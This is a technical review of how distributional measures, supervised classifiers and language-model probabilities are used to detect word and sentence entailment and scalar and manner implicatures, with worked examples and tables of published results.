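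They also point out that replacing *cat* with *animal* is safe in "a cat is asleep" but not in "all cats are asleep" or "a cat is not asleep". Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, add that people seldom write "the vertebrate barks", even though a barking dog is a barking vertebrate. Specific words therefore have contexts that their broader terms lack, so researchers measure the degree of inclusion instead of requiring it to be complete.

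Suppose a small collection of text gives these counts:

| Context | *dog* | *animal* |
|---|---|---|
| barks | 6 | 2 |
| leash | 4 | 0 |
| eats | 6 | 10 |
| sleeps | 4 | 6 |
| zoo | 0 | 8 |
| wild | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 20 | 40 |

A measure called Weeds precision is the share of the first word's counts that fall on contexts the second word also has. With $x_c$ as the count of word $x$ in context $c$,

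$$\text{WeedsPrec}(x \to y) = \frac{\sum_{c:\, y_c > 0} x_c}{\sum_c x_c}$$

*Dog* and *animal* share the contexts barking, eating and sleeping. These make up 16/20 of the total for *dog*, so the score from *dog* to *animal* is 0.80. They make up 18/40 of the total for *animal*, so the score in the other direction is 0.45. The cosine is 0.47 in both directions.

ClarkeDE, another inclusion measure, counts a shared context only up to the smaller of the two counts:

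$$\text{ClarkeDE}(x \to y) = \frac{\sum_c \min(x_c, y_c)}{\sum_c x_c}$$

This gives 12/20, or 0.60, from *dog* to *animal* and 12/40, or 0.30, from *animal* to *dog*. The numerator is the same in both directions, so the score is always higher from the word with the smaller total. On raw counts, then, ClarkeDE predicts that the rarer word entails the more common one. If the text mentioned dogs three times as often, with the same mix of contexts, the scores would be 0.30 and 0.45, and *animal* would appear to entail *dog*. The same rule holds for invCL, a popular combination of the two ClarkeDE scores. It is the square root of the product of $\text{ClarkeDE}(x \to y)$ and $1 - \text{ClarkeDE}(y \to x)$, and a little algebra shows that it is also higher from the word with the smaller total.

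Weeds precision doesn't have this problem, but a few chance co-occurrences can change it sharply. If the text mentioned a dog once at a zoo and once in the wild, every context of *animal* would also be a context of *dog*, and the score from *animal* to *dog* would jump from 0.45 to 1. Chance co-occurrences become more likely as the text grows. Researchers often replace the counts with pointwise mutual information, which gives them less weight.

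Shwartz and colleagues compared many of these measures on four collections of word pairs. Some pairs are a word and its broader term, and the rest have other relations, such as part and whole or opposites. The researchers ranked the pairs by each measure and scored each ranking by average precision, which is 1 when all the broader-term pairs come first. A random order scores roughly the share of broader-term pairs in the list. The table shows the measure that did best on the top 100 for each collection.

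| Collection | Best measure | Top 100 | Whole list | Share of broader-term pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVALution | invCL | 0.66 | 0.35 | 27% |
| BLESS | invCL | 0.54 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Lenci/Benotto | APSyn | 0.62 | 0.38 | 39% |
| Weeds | ClarkeDE | 0.91 | 0.44 | 50% |

The measures find some clear cases, but over the whole list only the EVALution score is better than that of a random order. APSyn, which scored best on the third collection, is symmetric. Opposites were the hardest relation to distinguish from broader terms. Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no single measure works consistently.

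### Training on red cars

One can also train a classifier to find what distinguishes entailing pairs from examples, without writing a formula for inclusion. In 2012, Baroni, Bernardi and colleagues, in *Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics*, found an easy source of examples. Nearly every phrase made of an adjective and a noun entails the noun, since a red car is a car. They removed the exceptions from a list of 300 common adjectives by hand (a word like *fake* would be one) and treated each phrase as a single word, counting its contexts in 2.83 billion words of text. This gave 1,246 entailing pairs like *big cat* and *cat*. For pairs without entailment, they shuffled the nouns, as in *big cat* and *dog*.

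They compressed the vectors to 300 dimensions, joined each pair's two vectors end to end, and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the best boundary between two groups. The test pairs contained no such phrases. Half were noun pairs from WordNet, such as *pope* and *leader*, and half were negative examples. A third of the negatives were real pairs reversed (*leader* and *pope*), and the rest came from shuffling the words.

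| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the noun pairs themselves | 88.6% |
| Inclusion measure (balAPinc) | 70.4% |
| Classifier trained on adjective–noun pairs | 69.3% |
| Cosine | 57.6% |
| "The rarer word entails the more common one" | 53.3% |

BalAPinc gives extra weight to each word's strongest contexts and combines inclusion with a symmetric similarity score. Its threshold also came from the adjective–noun pairs, and the best threshold for the noun pairs was almost the same (0.24 against 0.26). Some relation between *red car* and *car* evidently also holds between *pope* and *leader*, and the classifier detected it without being trained on any noun pairs.

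It is less clear that the method learned the direction of entailment, since the training pairs never contained a reversal like *car* and *red car*. A method that could detect which words belong together, but not their order, would get about 83% of the test pairs right, failing only on the reversed ones. A method that could only identify the broader word would get about 67%, assuming that the shuffling kept the broader words in second place. Baroni and colleagues give one accuracy for all the test pairs together, so 69% could come from either ability or from some of each.

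### All dogs, some dogs

Their second experiment is more ambitious because it concerns words like *all* and *some*, which LSA largely ignores. They took 12 such words and picked 30 ordered pairs whose logic is clear. In 13 pairs the first word entails the second (*all* and *some*, *many* and *several*), and in 17 it does not (*some* and *all*). They combined these pairs with thousands of nouns to make 15,992 test items, such as "does *all dogs* entail *some dogs*?" Answering "no" every time would get 52.9% right.

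When Baroni and colleagues held out one of the 30 pairs for testing and trained on the other 29, accuracy was 78.1%. When they held out every pair containing a given word, such as *all*, it was 71.0%. The classifier trained on phrases like "red cars" got 52.4% and balAPinc got 52.5%, no better than guessing. Baroni and colleagues take this as support for the distinction in logic between nouns, which stand for sets of things, and phrases like "all dogs", which stand for something more abstract. On this view, entailment between nouns and entailment between such phrases are different relations.

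The 78.1% average conceals very uneven results.

| Pair | Entails? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| *all* to *some* | yes | 99% |
| *some* to *all* | no | 99% |
| *several* to *some* | yes | 76% |
| *many* to *several* | yes | 19% |
| *few* to *many* | no | 20% |
| *both* to *several* | no | 15% |
| *both* to *either* | yes | 2% |

The classifier gets both directions of *all* and *some* right, which cosine similarity cannot do. But a rule about single words would also get them right. In the 30 pairs, *all* always entails the other phrase when it comes first and is never entailed when it comes second. Even with *all* to *some* held out, the training data contain *all* to *several*, *many* and *most*, each an entailment. The failures fit this explanation too. The classifier wrongly accepted *both* to *several* 85% of the time, and in every other pair where *several* comes second, it is entailed.

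Baroni and colleagues saw the same danger in a version of the classifier that used only the vectors of *all*, *some* and other quantifiers, without the nouns. Its accuracy fell from 70.2% to 56.0% when it was tested on a new quantifier, and they suggest that it had learned ad hoc rules such as "*all* entails everything". The full classifier scored 71.0% on new quantifiers, so it must have learned something more general. It is still unknown what that is, and the researchers left the question to future work.

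### Learning what a typical broad term looks like

In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) found this kind of shortcut in classifiers for nouns. The classifiers learned whether the second word is a typical broad term, like *animal* or *vehicle*, and largely ignored whether the first word entails it. One cause is what they called lexical memorization. If *animal* is the second word of fifty entailing pairs in the training data, the classifier can accept any new pair ending in *animal*.

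As a control, they split the data so that no word in the training pairs appeared in the test pairs, and accuracy fell sharply. Shwartz and colleagues later got a much smaller drop with the same kind of split. They point out that the earlier split discarded about half of the pairs and divided the rest equally between training and testing, which left little to train on, whereas theirs discarded about 30% and used roughly 90% of the remainder for training.

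The smaller drop is not good evidence that the classifiers learned the relation, because test words can resemble training words. *Device* was in one training set and *appliance* in the corresponding test set. Both are typical broad terms with similar vectors, so a classifier can learn that a whole region of the vector space contains broad terms, even when the training and test sets share no words.

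A better control pairs a word with a broad term that belongs to a different word. Shwartz and colleagues added 139 such mismatched pairs, such as *rifle* and *animal* or *salmon* and *weapon*, to a test of broader-term pairs against random ones. The best classifier wrongly accepted 121 of them, and its average precision fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The average precision of an untrained inclusion measure combined with cosine rose from 0.818 to 0.882.

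The reason is partly algebraic. Their classifier, like many others, was linear. It multiplied the joined vectors by fixed weights and added up the results, so its score for a pair is

$$s(x, y) = a \cdot x + b \cdot y + k$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the learned weights and $k$ is a constant. Each word contributes a fixed amount, whatever the other word is. It follows that

$$s(\textit{rifle}, \textit{weapon}) + s(\textit{salmon}, \textit{animal}) = s(\textit{rifle}, \textit{animal}) + s(\textit{salmon}, \textit{weapon})$$

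If the classifier accepts both correct pairs by scoring them above zero, the sum on the right is also above zero, so the classifier must accept at least one of the mismatched pairs. No amount of training data can change this. Using the difference between the two vectors instead of joining them gives the same result.

The red-car classifier avoids both problems. It multiplies the features of one word by those of the other, so it can represent how well the two words match, and Baroni and colleagues guessed that this was essential to its success. It also had no single words to memorise, because the nouns in its training data were shuffled so that each appeared equally often with and without entailment. The 88.6% for the classifier trained directly on noun pairs is more doubtful, since broad terms recur in those pairs.

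### Candidates that all go together

A method that measures association well can still easily reject random and mismatched pairs. Schmitt and Schütze (2019) removed this advantage in *SherLIiC* by choosing only candidates with strong distributional evidence. They extracted relations between named people, places and organisations, such as "is president of" and "is representing", from a large collection of web pages. Two relations became a candidate pair if they held between many of the same pairs of names, far more than chance would predict.

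At least five people then judged each candidate. They read a fact such as "location B is annexing location A" and said whether a second statement was then certain, such as "B is taking control of A" or "B is bordered by A." Although all 3,985 candidates had passed the statistical filter, only a third were accepted by a majority of their judges.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true entailments it finds.

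| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.499 |
| Weeds precision | 0.498–0.517 |
| ESIM, a neural network trained on another entailment dataset | 0.531 |
| Cosine of mean word2vec vectors | 0.559 |
| Best combination of word2vec and relation vectors | 0.605 |

Weeds precision, an asymmetric measure, did worse here than a plain cosine between word2vec vectors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Weeds precision compared relations by the pairs of names they connect, and the filter had already selected candidates for overlap in those pairs, whereas the word2vec vectors came from other text and so added new information. Still, the gap between 0.499 and 0.559 is a reasonable estimate of how little a mean vector contributes once every candidate is strongly associated.

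SherLIiC also assigns a type to each argument of a relation, because the same verb can support different inferences. If a person runs a company, the person leads it, but a computer that runs a program doesn't lead it. A static vector for *run* is the same in both cases.

### Degrees of entailment between short sentences

Most sentences occur too rarely to count their contexts, so inclusion measures need sentence vectors composed from word vectors. In *Sentence Entailment in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, Sadrzadeh, Kartsaklis and Balkır (2015) tested this approach against human ratings. They paired verbs and nouns with broader or narrower terms from WordNet and kept 23 pairs of two-word phrases and 12 pairs of three-word sentences. Sixteen specialists in logic or computational linguistics rated each pair from 1 (no entailment) to 7 (full entailment).

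| First phrase | Second phrase | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| recommend development | suggest improvement | 5.4 |
| people strike | group attacks | 4.3 |
| boy recognizes | man remembers | 2.9 |
| confirm number | approve performance | 1.8 |
| editor threatens | application predicts | 1.1 |

Ratings were above 4 where both words of the first phrase entail their counterparts in the second, and below 2 where neither does. Even the best pairs were rated well below 7. Entailment between dictionary senses doesn't guarantee entailment between phrases, and "people strike" may have reminded the raters of a labour dispute.

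To compose a phrase, Sadrzadeh and colleagues started from the nouns that the verb takes in a large body of text, weighted each by its similarity to the noun in the phrase, added them up, and multiplied the result number by number with the verb's own vector. They then treated each phrase's vector as a probability distribution over contexts. With $a$ for the narrower phrase and $b$ for the broader one, the score is

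$$R = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad D = \sum_c a_c \ln \frac{a_c}{b_c}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows when $a$ puts weight on contexts that are rare for $b$. It is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite if $a$ has even one context that $b$ lacks. In the table of counts above, *leash* alone would make the score from *dog* to *animal* zero. To avoid this, researchers smooth the counts first or use compressed vectors.

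On the two-word phrases, the composed vectors had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, as high as the agreement among the raters. The verb's vector alone got 0.24. Density matrices, which represent a word by a table of which contexts occur together, got 0.42 or 0.48, depending on how the researchers built them, but were better at sorting the pairs into entailing and not entailing. On the 12 longer sentences, the best composed vectors got 0.72, and adding the word vectors got 0.68.

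These samples are too small to rank the methods reliably. With 23 items, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75. More importantly, the low-rated pairs are rated low because their words are unrelated, and the set contains no reversed pairs like "suggest improvement" and "recommend development". A symmetric score such as cosine, which the published comparison omits, might have done just as well.

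Kartsaklis and Sadrzadeh then built the missing test from 423 entailing pairs, such as "woman marries man" and "female joins male", with the same pairs reversed as negative examples. They scored each method by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen entailing pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen reversed one. Any symmetric measure gets exactly 0.5, because it gives a pair and its reversal the same score.

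Their own measure, SAPinc, goes through the contexts of the first phrase from strongest to weakest and checks whether each is at least as strong for the second phrase. The table shows its results for different ways of composing the vectors.

| Composition | Subject–verb | Verb–object | Subject–verb–object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb alone | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Adding word vectors | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
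| Multiplying word vectors | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Best method using the verb's typical nouns | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Addition, the basis of the mean vector, does clearly worse than multiplication. A sum contains every context of every word, so even a short sentence has nearly all contexts, and inclusion is weak evidence of entailment. A product keeps only the contexts that the words share. The mean vector, the usual choice for representing a sentence, is therefore poorly suited to testing entailment, and the symmetry of the cosine is a separate problem.

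Scores above 0.8 show that the vectors contain information about which phrase is broader, but not that the method recognised entailment. The test contains reversed pairs but no mismatched ones, while the human ratings have the opposite gap. A method could place "female joins male" above "woman marries man" by scoring each phrase separately for how general it sounds. It would then also accept "woman marries man" as entailing "work shows evidence". The switched-pair control that revealed this problem in the noun classifiers would be easy to add.

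### Reading entailment off the probability of text

All of these methods compare the words' contexts. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, instead used the probability that one sentence follows another. They argue that speakers mostly say what they believe and avoid telling listeners what they already know, so few people say "I have a cat" after "I have two cats". If entailed sentences are rare for this reason, the statistics of text contain information about entailment.

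They first prove a result for a simple speaker, who picks each sentence at random from all the true ones, with stopping always one of the options. For this speaker, sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$ if and only if the text $xy$ is exactly as probable as $xx$.

Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two cats, and a speaker can say only "John has no cat", "John has a cat" or "John has two cats". At each step, the speaker is equally likely to say any of the true sentences or to stop. That gives three options if John has two cats and two options otherwise. The probability of saying "two cats" and then "a cat" is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27, and so is the probability of saying "two cats" twice. Because these are equal, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". In the other direction, saying "a cat" and then "two cats" also has a probability of 1/27, but saying "a cat" twice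 has a probability of 13/108, more than three times as high. So "John has a cat" doesn't entail "John has two cats". The two mixed texts are equally probable, so the direction of entailment shows only when each is compared with its first sentence repeated.

Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem uses a more realistic model, which they call a Gricean speaker after the philosopher Paul Grice. A speaker with beliefs $w$ produces a text $z$ with probability

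$$p(z \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(z; w) - c(z)\big)$$

$I(z; w)$ is how much the text tells a listener about $w$, $c(z)$ is the cost of saying it (its length, for example), and $\alpha$ sets how much informing the listener matters. The listener takes in everything at once, so a sentence that follows from earlier ones adds no information. Writing \$ for the end of a text, Merrill and colleagues state the test as follows:

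$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

Half of the proof is short. If $x$ entails $y$, then neither saying $y$ after $x$ nor stopping adds information. These options differ only in cost, so the left side equals $\exp(c(\$) - c(y))$. Every sentence entails itself, so the right side, where $y$ follows $y$, has the same value. Dividing by the probability of stopping removes the speaker's other reasons for saying more or less, and repeating $y$ measures its cost.

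The published proof that equality implies entailment has a gap. The probabilities are averages over all the beliefs a speaker might have, and the proof concludes that if two averages are equal, their corresponding terms must be equal too. But differences between the terms can cancel out. For example, a sentence that is false on most of the beliefs compatible with $x$, but very informative on the rest, can produce the same average as one that adds nothing. In a later erratum, the researchers acknowledged that rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test.

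Merrill and colleagues also estimated how much text one would need to apply the test by counting. Testing four-word sentences would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 was trained on, and each extra word multiplies that amount by about 21. Testing ten-word sentences would require ten million times as much text as GPT-3's training data.

A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, which avoids the counting. But the test needs the probability of the same sentence appearing twice in a row, which people hardly ever write, so ordinary training does little to make that estimate accurate. In an artificial language with three possible states of the world and a simulated Gricean speaker, a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two gave scores much closer to equality for entailing pairs. Merrill and colleagues doubted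 that the neural models of 2022 could do the same with real language.

### The test works backwards

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, ran the test on several families of models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They used the logarithm of the equation as a score:

$$E(x, y) = \log p(xy) - \log p(x\$) - \log p(yy) + \log p(y\$)$$

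In theory, entailing pairs should score about zero and other pairs higher. On four large entailment datasets, the score separated entailing pairs from the rest clearly better than chance, though far from perfectly. But entailing pairs had the higher scores, so an entailed sentence was a more likely continuation under the models, not a redundant one. Better language models gave stronger results. During Pythia-12b's training, performance on three of the datasets rose steeply at around a billion words and word fragments.

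The reversal remained when the researchers compared entailing pairs only with neutral ones, so it isn't explained by contradictions, which speakers avoid for a different reason. They also trained a small regression to predict entailment from the four log probabilities alone. It gave the first two terms weights of about equal size and opposite sign, as in the reversed test, and gave the other two smaller, less consistent weights. The researchers suspect that transformers copy too readily from earlier text and therefore overestimate the probability of a repeated sentence.

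The researchers tested whether people are as concise as the theory assumes by looking for sentences that the five preceding sentences entail. Two entailment classifiers had to agree on each case, and the researchers then checked the cases by hand. Such sentences made up 0.24% of the sample from Wikipedia and 1.88% of the sample from news articles. Even on a generous estimate, a Gricean speaker should produce them at most about 0.005% of the time.

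Roughly 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions, like a restaurant reviewer's furious "Not an orange- a lemon", and 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one reviewer made several specific complaints about some oysters and then added that the oysters were disappointing. That last comment adds almost no new information, but it gives the point of the review.

Merrill and colleagues tried two repairs to the theory. The first assumes that speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, so saying the first sentence several times should cancel the effect and restore the original direction. Instead, the reversed test worked even better. The second, which they prefer, is that a good argument makes its conclusion easier to take in, so speakers like to state the conclusion after the reasons. This could produce the reversal, but it doesn't yet predict where the reversal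 should occur. On smaller sets built around one construction each, the reversed test worked for passives and for *all* and *some*, while the original direction worked better for *and* and *or*, and mostly for numbers. They also note that systematic errors in the models' probabilities alone might produce the reversal.

Word association could also explain part of the result. A sentence that follows from another usually shares its topic and many of its words, and any decent language model gives a high probability to a continuation on the same topic. The published baseline controls for sentence length but not for shared words. In the large datasets, the non-entailing pairs are also not reversals of the entailing pairs, so a model can score well without detecting the direction of entailment. One could score each one-way entailment in both orders with the same model, which keeps the shared words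 identical, and count how often the true direction gets the higher score.

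## Testing implicature, and whether word meaning should include it

The probability test for entailment uses Paul Grice's idea that speakers try to be informative without wasting words, which Grice himself used to explain implicature. If Alice says "Some of the students passed the exam", most listeners conclude that not all of them did, although her sentence would still be true if everyone had passed. They assume that Alice knows the results and would have said "all" if it were true, because that would have been worth mentioning. Linguists call this a scalar implicature, because *some* and *all* lie on a scale from weaker to stronger. Alice can cancel it by adding "in fact, all of them did".

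A manner implicature comes from an odd choice of words. "The intruders caused the victims to die" is a roundabout way of saying that the intruders killed the victims, so listeners look for a reason for the wording. They are likely to conclude that the intruders caused the deaths in an odd, indirect way.

In both cases the listener compares the sentence with another one that the speaker could have used. A relatedness score is calculated without that unspoken sentence, and word overlap can easily be higher for a contradiction than for an implicature. "Some cashiers exercise" suggests "Not all cashiers exercise", and their Dice score is 0.57. "All cashiers exercise" contradicts "Not all cashiers exercise", but their Dice score is 0.86.

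The same word can also produce the implicature in one sentence and not in another. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (Hu, Levy and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from recorded telephone calls. People tend to think that "I like some country music" means much the same as "I like some, but not all, country music". They don't tend to think the meaning stays the same when "but not all" is added to a 15-word remark about what would help a group of people "to appreciate some of the things that we have here". The Dice scores are 0.77 for the first pair and 0.91 for the second, because the second sentence is longer.

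### Cosines for implied sentences

Cong (2024), in *Manner implicatures in large language models*, tested whether cosines separate implied sentences from entailed ones. Some of the materials use double negatives. "I'm not unaware of it" is logically equivalent to "I'm aware of it", but a speaker who chooses the longer form usually means something more, either "I'm slightly aware of it" or "I'm damn well aware of it". Cong took sentences with suitable adjectives from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, and automatically generated all four versions of each. After removing unnatural sentences and those over 20 words, Cong had 402 sets.

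For comparison, Cong took 1,199 sets of sentences about *some*, *all* and similar words from an existing dataset of scalar implicatures. Cong also took 1,094 neutral pairs from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with entailment labels. Cong predicted that equivalent sentences would have the highest cosines, followed by entailed, then implied, then neutral ones.

The table shows the average cosine for each kind of pair, with the Dice score of one example. The T5 and RoBERTa models had extra training to produce sentence vectors. The last two columns use embeddings from OpenAI and Google.

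| Pair | Dice (example) | GloVe | T5 | RoBERTa | GPT-3 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (*two men standing in a boat*, *a few men fishing on a boat*) | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Entailed (*all*, *some*) | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Implied (*some*, *not all*) | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Equivalent (*aware*, *not unaware*) | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
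| Entailed (*slightly aware*, *aware*) | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Entailed (*damn well aware*, *aware*) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Implied (*not unaware*, *slightly aware*) | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Implied (*not unaware*, *damn well aware*) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The first three rows seem to support the prediction. GloVe averages 0.83 for neutral, 0.96 for entailed and 0.95 for implied pairs, and of the contextual models, only RoBERTa separates them better.

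But Cong controlled for sentence length and not for shared words. The two sentences about cashiers have the same noun and verb and differ only in *some* and *not all*. The neutral pairs typically describe different actions, and they come from a different collection, which Cong acknowledges is a weakness. The average of 0.95 for implied pairs therefore shows only that sentences with the same content words have similar vectors. "No cashiers exercise" contradicts "Some cashiers exercise", but their cosine would probably be just as high. The study included no contradictory pairs that could test this.

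Overlap also explains a result that Cong found puzzling. No model gave the equivalent sentences the highest cosine, although they mean the same thing. Suppose the plain sentence has $n$ different words. Changing *aware* to *not unaware* removes one word and adds two, while inserting *slightly* removes nothing. The Dice scores for the five kinds of pair, in the order entailed (*slightly*), entailed (*damn well*), equivalent, implied (*slightly*) and implied (*damn well*), are

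$$\frac{2n}{2n+1} > \frac{2n}{2n+2} > \frac{2n-2}{2n+1} > \frac{2n-2}{2n+2} > \frac{2n-2}{2n+3}$$

This order holds for any sentence length, as long as the sentence doesn't already contain the inserted words. GloVe's averages follow it, with ties, and T5's and RoBERTa's differ only in the order of the first two. Cong takes the low ranking of the equivalent pairs as a sign that the models don't represent these shades of meaning. That may be right, but shared words would produce the same ranking either way.

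It's also unclear what the right cosine would be. "I'm not unaware of it" can suggest "slightly aware" or "damn well aware", which are nearly opposites. Listeners have to use the tone and the situation to decide which is meant, and Cong's items provide neither. The predicted ranking comes from linguistic theory, and nobody rated these pairs for similarity.

### The same two readings after different sentences

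Cong also ran a better-designed test on the roundabout killing and similar items, in which the two possible readings stay the same and only the sentence before them changes. After "The intruders caused the victims to die", "The intruders killed the victims indirectly" should be less surprising to a language model than "The intruders killed the victims directly". After "The intruders killed the victims", the reverse should be true. Other items contrast "I had the ability to fix it", which suggests the speaker didn't fix it, with "I was able to fix it", which suggests the speaker did. A model succeeds on a pair only if it gets both sentences right, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

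None of the seven models tested succeeded on more than 6.2% of the 96 pairs about causing. RoBERTa succeeded on 21% of the 123 pairs about ability, and the others succeeded on none. RoBERTa's score rose to 49% when Cong left out a question about what the speaker intended to convey. The other six models nearly always favoured the same reading, whichever sentence came first.

This is a strict test, since a model might find "indirectly" more likely after the roundabout sentence than after the other and still fail because "directly" is more likely overall. Measuring how far each model's preference shifts between the two sentences would be fairer. But unlike in the cosine comparison, a model gets no credit for merely associating *intruders* and *victims* with one of the readings.

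### Some scales produce the inference more often than others

How often people draw a scalar implicature varies a great deal from one pair of words to another. Van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues tested this in *Scalar diversity* (2016) by asking participants, for example, whether they would conclude from a character saying "The student is intelligent" that, according to the speaker, the student is not brilliant. Everyone concluded "not always" from *sometimes*, but only 4% concluded "not hideous" from *ugly*.

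In *A Link Between Local Enrichment and Scalar Diversity*, Sun, Tian and Breheny (2018) repeated the experiment with the same 43 word pairs and a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings by word class.

| Word class | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | *some*, *all* | 76 |
| Modals | *may*, *will* | 64 |
| Verbs | *dislike*, *loathe* | 35 |
| Adjectives | *intelligent*, *brilliant* | 35 |

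Some of these answers may not reflect scalar implicature. Sun and colleagues point out that people may take "not brilliant" to mean "rather stupid" and so reject the inference. Hu and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem. If a film started at 2:30, people will agree that it didn't finish at 2:30, but only because films take time.

Similarity between the two words could strengthen or weaken the inference. If the words are too dissimilar, the listener may not think of the stronger one. But the listener may also infer little from the speaker's choice between words that are too similar, as might be the case with *special* and *unique*.

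Van Tiel and colleagues used LSA to measure semantic relatedness and found no effect. In Sun and colleagues' analysis, neither LSA relatedness nor the strength of association between the words predicted the ratings. The best predictor was whether the stronger word marks the end of its scale, as *always* does but *hideous* doesn't, which explained about 31% of the variation. How much stronger people judged that word to be than the weaker one explained about 11%.

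In the same journal article, they added a new factor, how natural sentences like "The water is hot so not warm" sound. Such a sentence makes sense only if *warm* itself means "warm but not hot". Word pairs whose sentences people accepted more readily also tended to produce stronger inferences, and this factor explained another 15%. So part of what looks like an inference about the speaker may come from a narrower reading of the word.

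### Similarity scores and scalar diversity

LSA might be too coarse a measure. Westera and Boleda tested this in *A closer look at scalar diversity using contextualized semantic similarity*, using van Tiel's data with LSA, word2vec, GloVe and ELMo. ELMo, a contextual model from 2018, gives each word a fixed vector in its first layer and adjusts that vector to the sentence in later layers. Its similarity score for *warm* and *hot* can therefore differ depending on whether the words describe sand or soup.

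The three static models explained hardly any of the variation in people's answers. ELMo explained at most 6% when the sentences had uninformative subjects ("That is warm") and 4% when they had informative ones ("The sand is warm"). People drew fewer inferences between words that were more similar in ELMo. With informative subjects, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity lowered the odds of a "yes" by about 40%, which would take a pair from 50% "yes" answers to about 38%.

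This small success came mostly from word class. ELMo gave much lower similarities to the four pairs of grammatical words, such as *some* and *all*, which also produce more inferences than most other pairs. Without those four pairs, the best models explained only about 1.5% of the variation. Adjusting the vectors to the sentence helped very little.

Participants always saw the stronger word in the question, so they didn't have to think of it themselves. Westera and Boleda suggest that this hid any benefit from closeness, leaving only the effect of words being too close. The cosine is also limited here because it gives the same score in both directions, whereas "It is warm" may suggest that it isn't hot, but "It is hot" doesn't suggest that it isn't warm.

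A static similarity score also can't explain why the strength of an implicature varies between sentences, because the cosine of *some* and *all* is the same in every sentence. The linguist Judith Degen collected ratings for over 1,300 telephone utterances containing *some*. People read each one with and without ", but not all," and rated how similar the two versions were, from 1 to 7. "I've seen some of them on repeats" scored 5.8, which indicates a strong implicature, while "That would take some planning" scored 1.4.

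In *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences*, Schuster, Chen and Degen (2019) trained a neural network on 954 of these utterances and tested it on the other 408. With word vectors from BERT, its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings. The network could use word order with either kind of vector, but it did worse with static GloVe vectors. It had learned, for example, that *some of the* produces a stronger inference than *some* alone, and that the inference is stronger when *some* is part of the subject.

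The network learned from human ratings which kinds of sentence go with the inference, but this doesn't mean that it reasoned about speakers. Adding the preceding conversation didn't improve its predictions, although people do use that context. When Schuster and colleagues collected new ratings without the conversation, these correlated only 0.68 with the originals.

### Expecting the word that the speaker didn't use

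Hu and colleagues used language models in a way closer to Grice's explanation, in which a listener should rule out the stronger word only if the speaker might well have used it. They estimated how likely the speaker was to use it from the probability a language model gives the word in a frame such as "The elephant is big, but not ___".

One difficulty is that the experiment may ask about *enormous* when the listener was thinking of *huge*. Hu and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities of many candidate words, weighting each by its GloVe cosine with the tested word. With $P(a)$ as the probability of candidate $a$ and $s$ as the tested word, the measure is

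$$-\log \frac{\sum_a P(a)\cos(v_s, v_a)}{\sum_a \cos(v_s, v_a)}$$

Suppose the only candidate words are *enormous*, *huge* and *red*, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.01, and cosines with *enormous* of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The average probability, weighted by cosine, is 0.172/2, or 0.086. This gives a surprisal of 3.5 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for *enormous* alone. The speaker describing the elephant could easily have chosen a word for "very big", so the inference should be fairly strong.

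For the telephone utterances, they used BERT and a short list of quantifiers. The weighted surprisal correlated with the ratings at −0.43, compared with −0.40 for the surprisal of *all* alone. The correlations are negative because a less expected alternative gives a weaker inference. Unlike the network trained by Schuster and colleagues, BERT was not trained on any of the ratings.

The weighting mattered more for comparisons between scales, where the researchers used GPT-2 and results from four earlier experiments.

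| Experiment | Tested word alone | Weighted by GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Ronai and Xiang | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Pankratz and van Tiel | not significant | −0.34 |
| Gotzner and colleagues | not significant | −0.42 |
| van Tiel and colleagues | not significant | −0.17 (not significant) |

Expectation therefore explains roughly 12 to 17% of the variation in three of the experiments. It fails on the fourth, where LSA, word2vec and GloVe similarities had also failed. That experiment had only 28 participants and ten ratings per item, so its data may be too noisy. The studies used different data, so it's hard to say how much better expectation is than plain similarity. Comparing both on the three newer datasets would settle this, but Hu and colleagues don't report how well the GloVe cosine predicts the ratings on its own.

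The result suggests that static vectors are useful for proposing alternative words. GloVe is good at finding words that mean roughly the same as *enormous*, which is the kind of association it learned. The language model then estimates whether a speaker would have used one of them in the given sentence.

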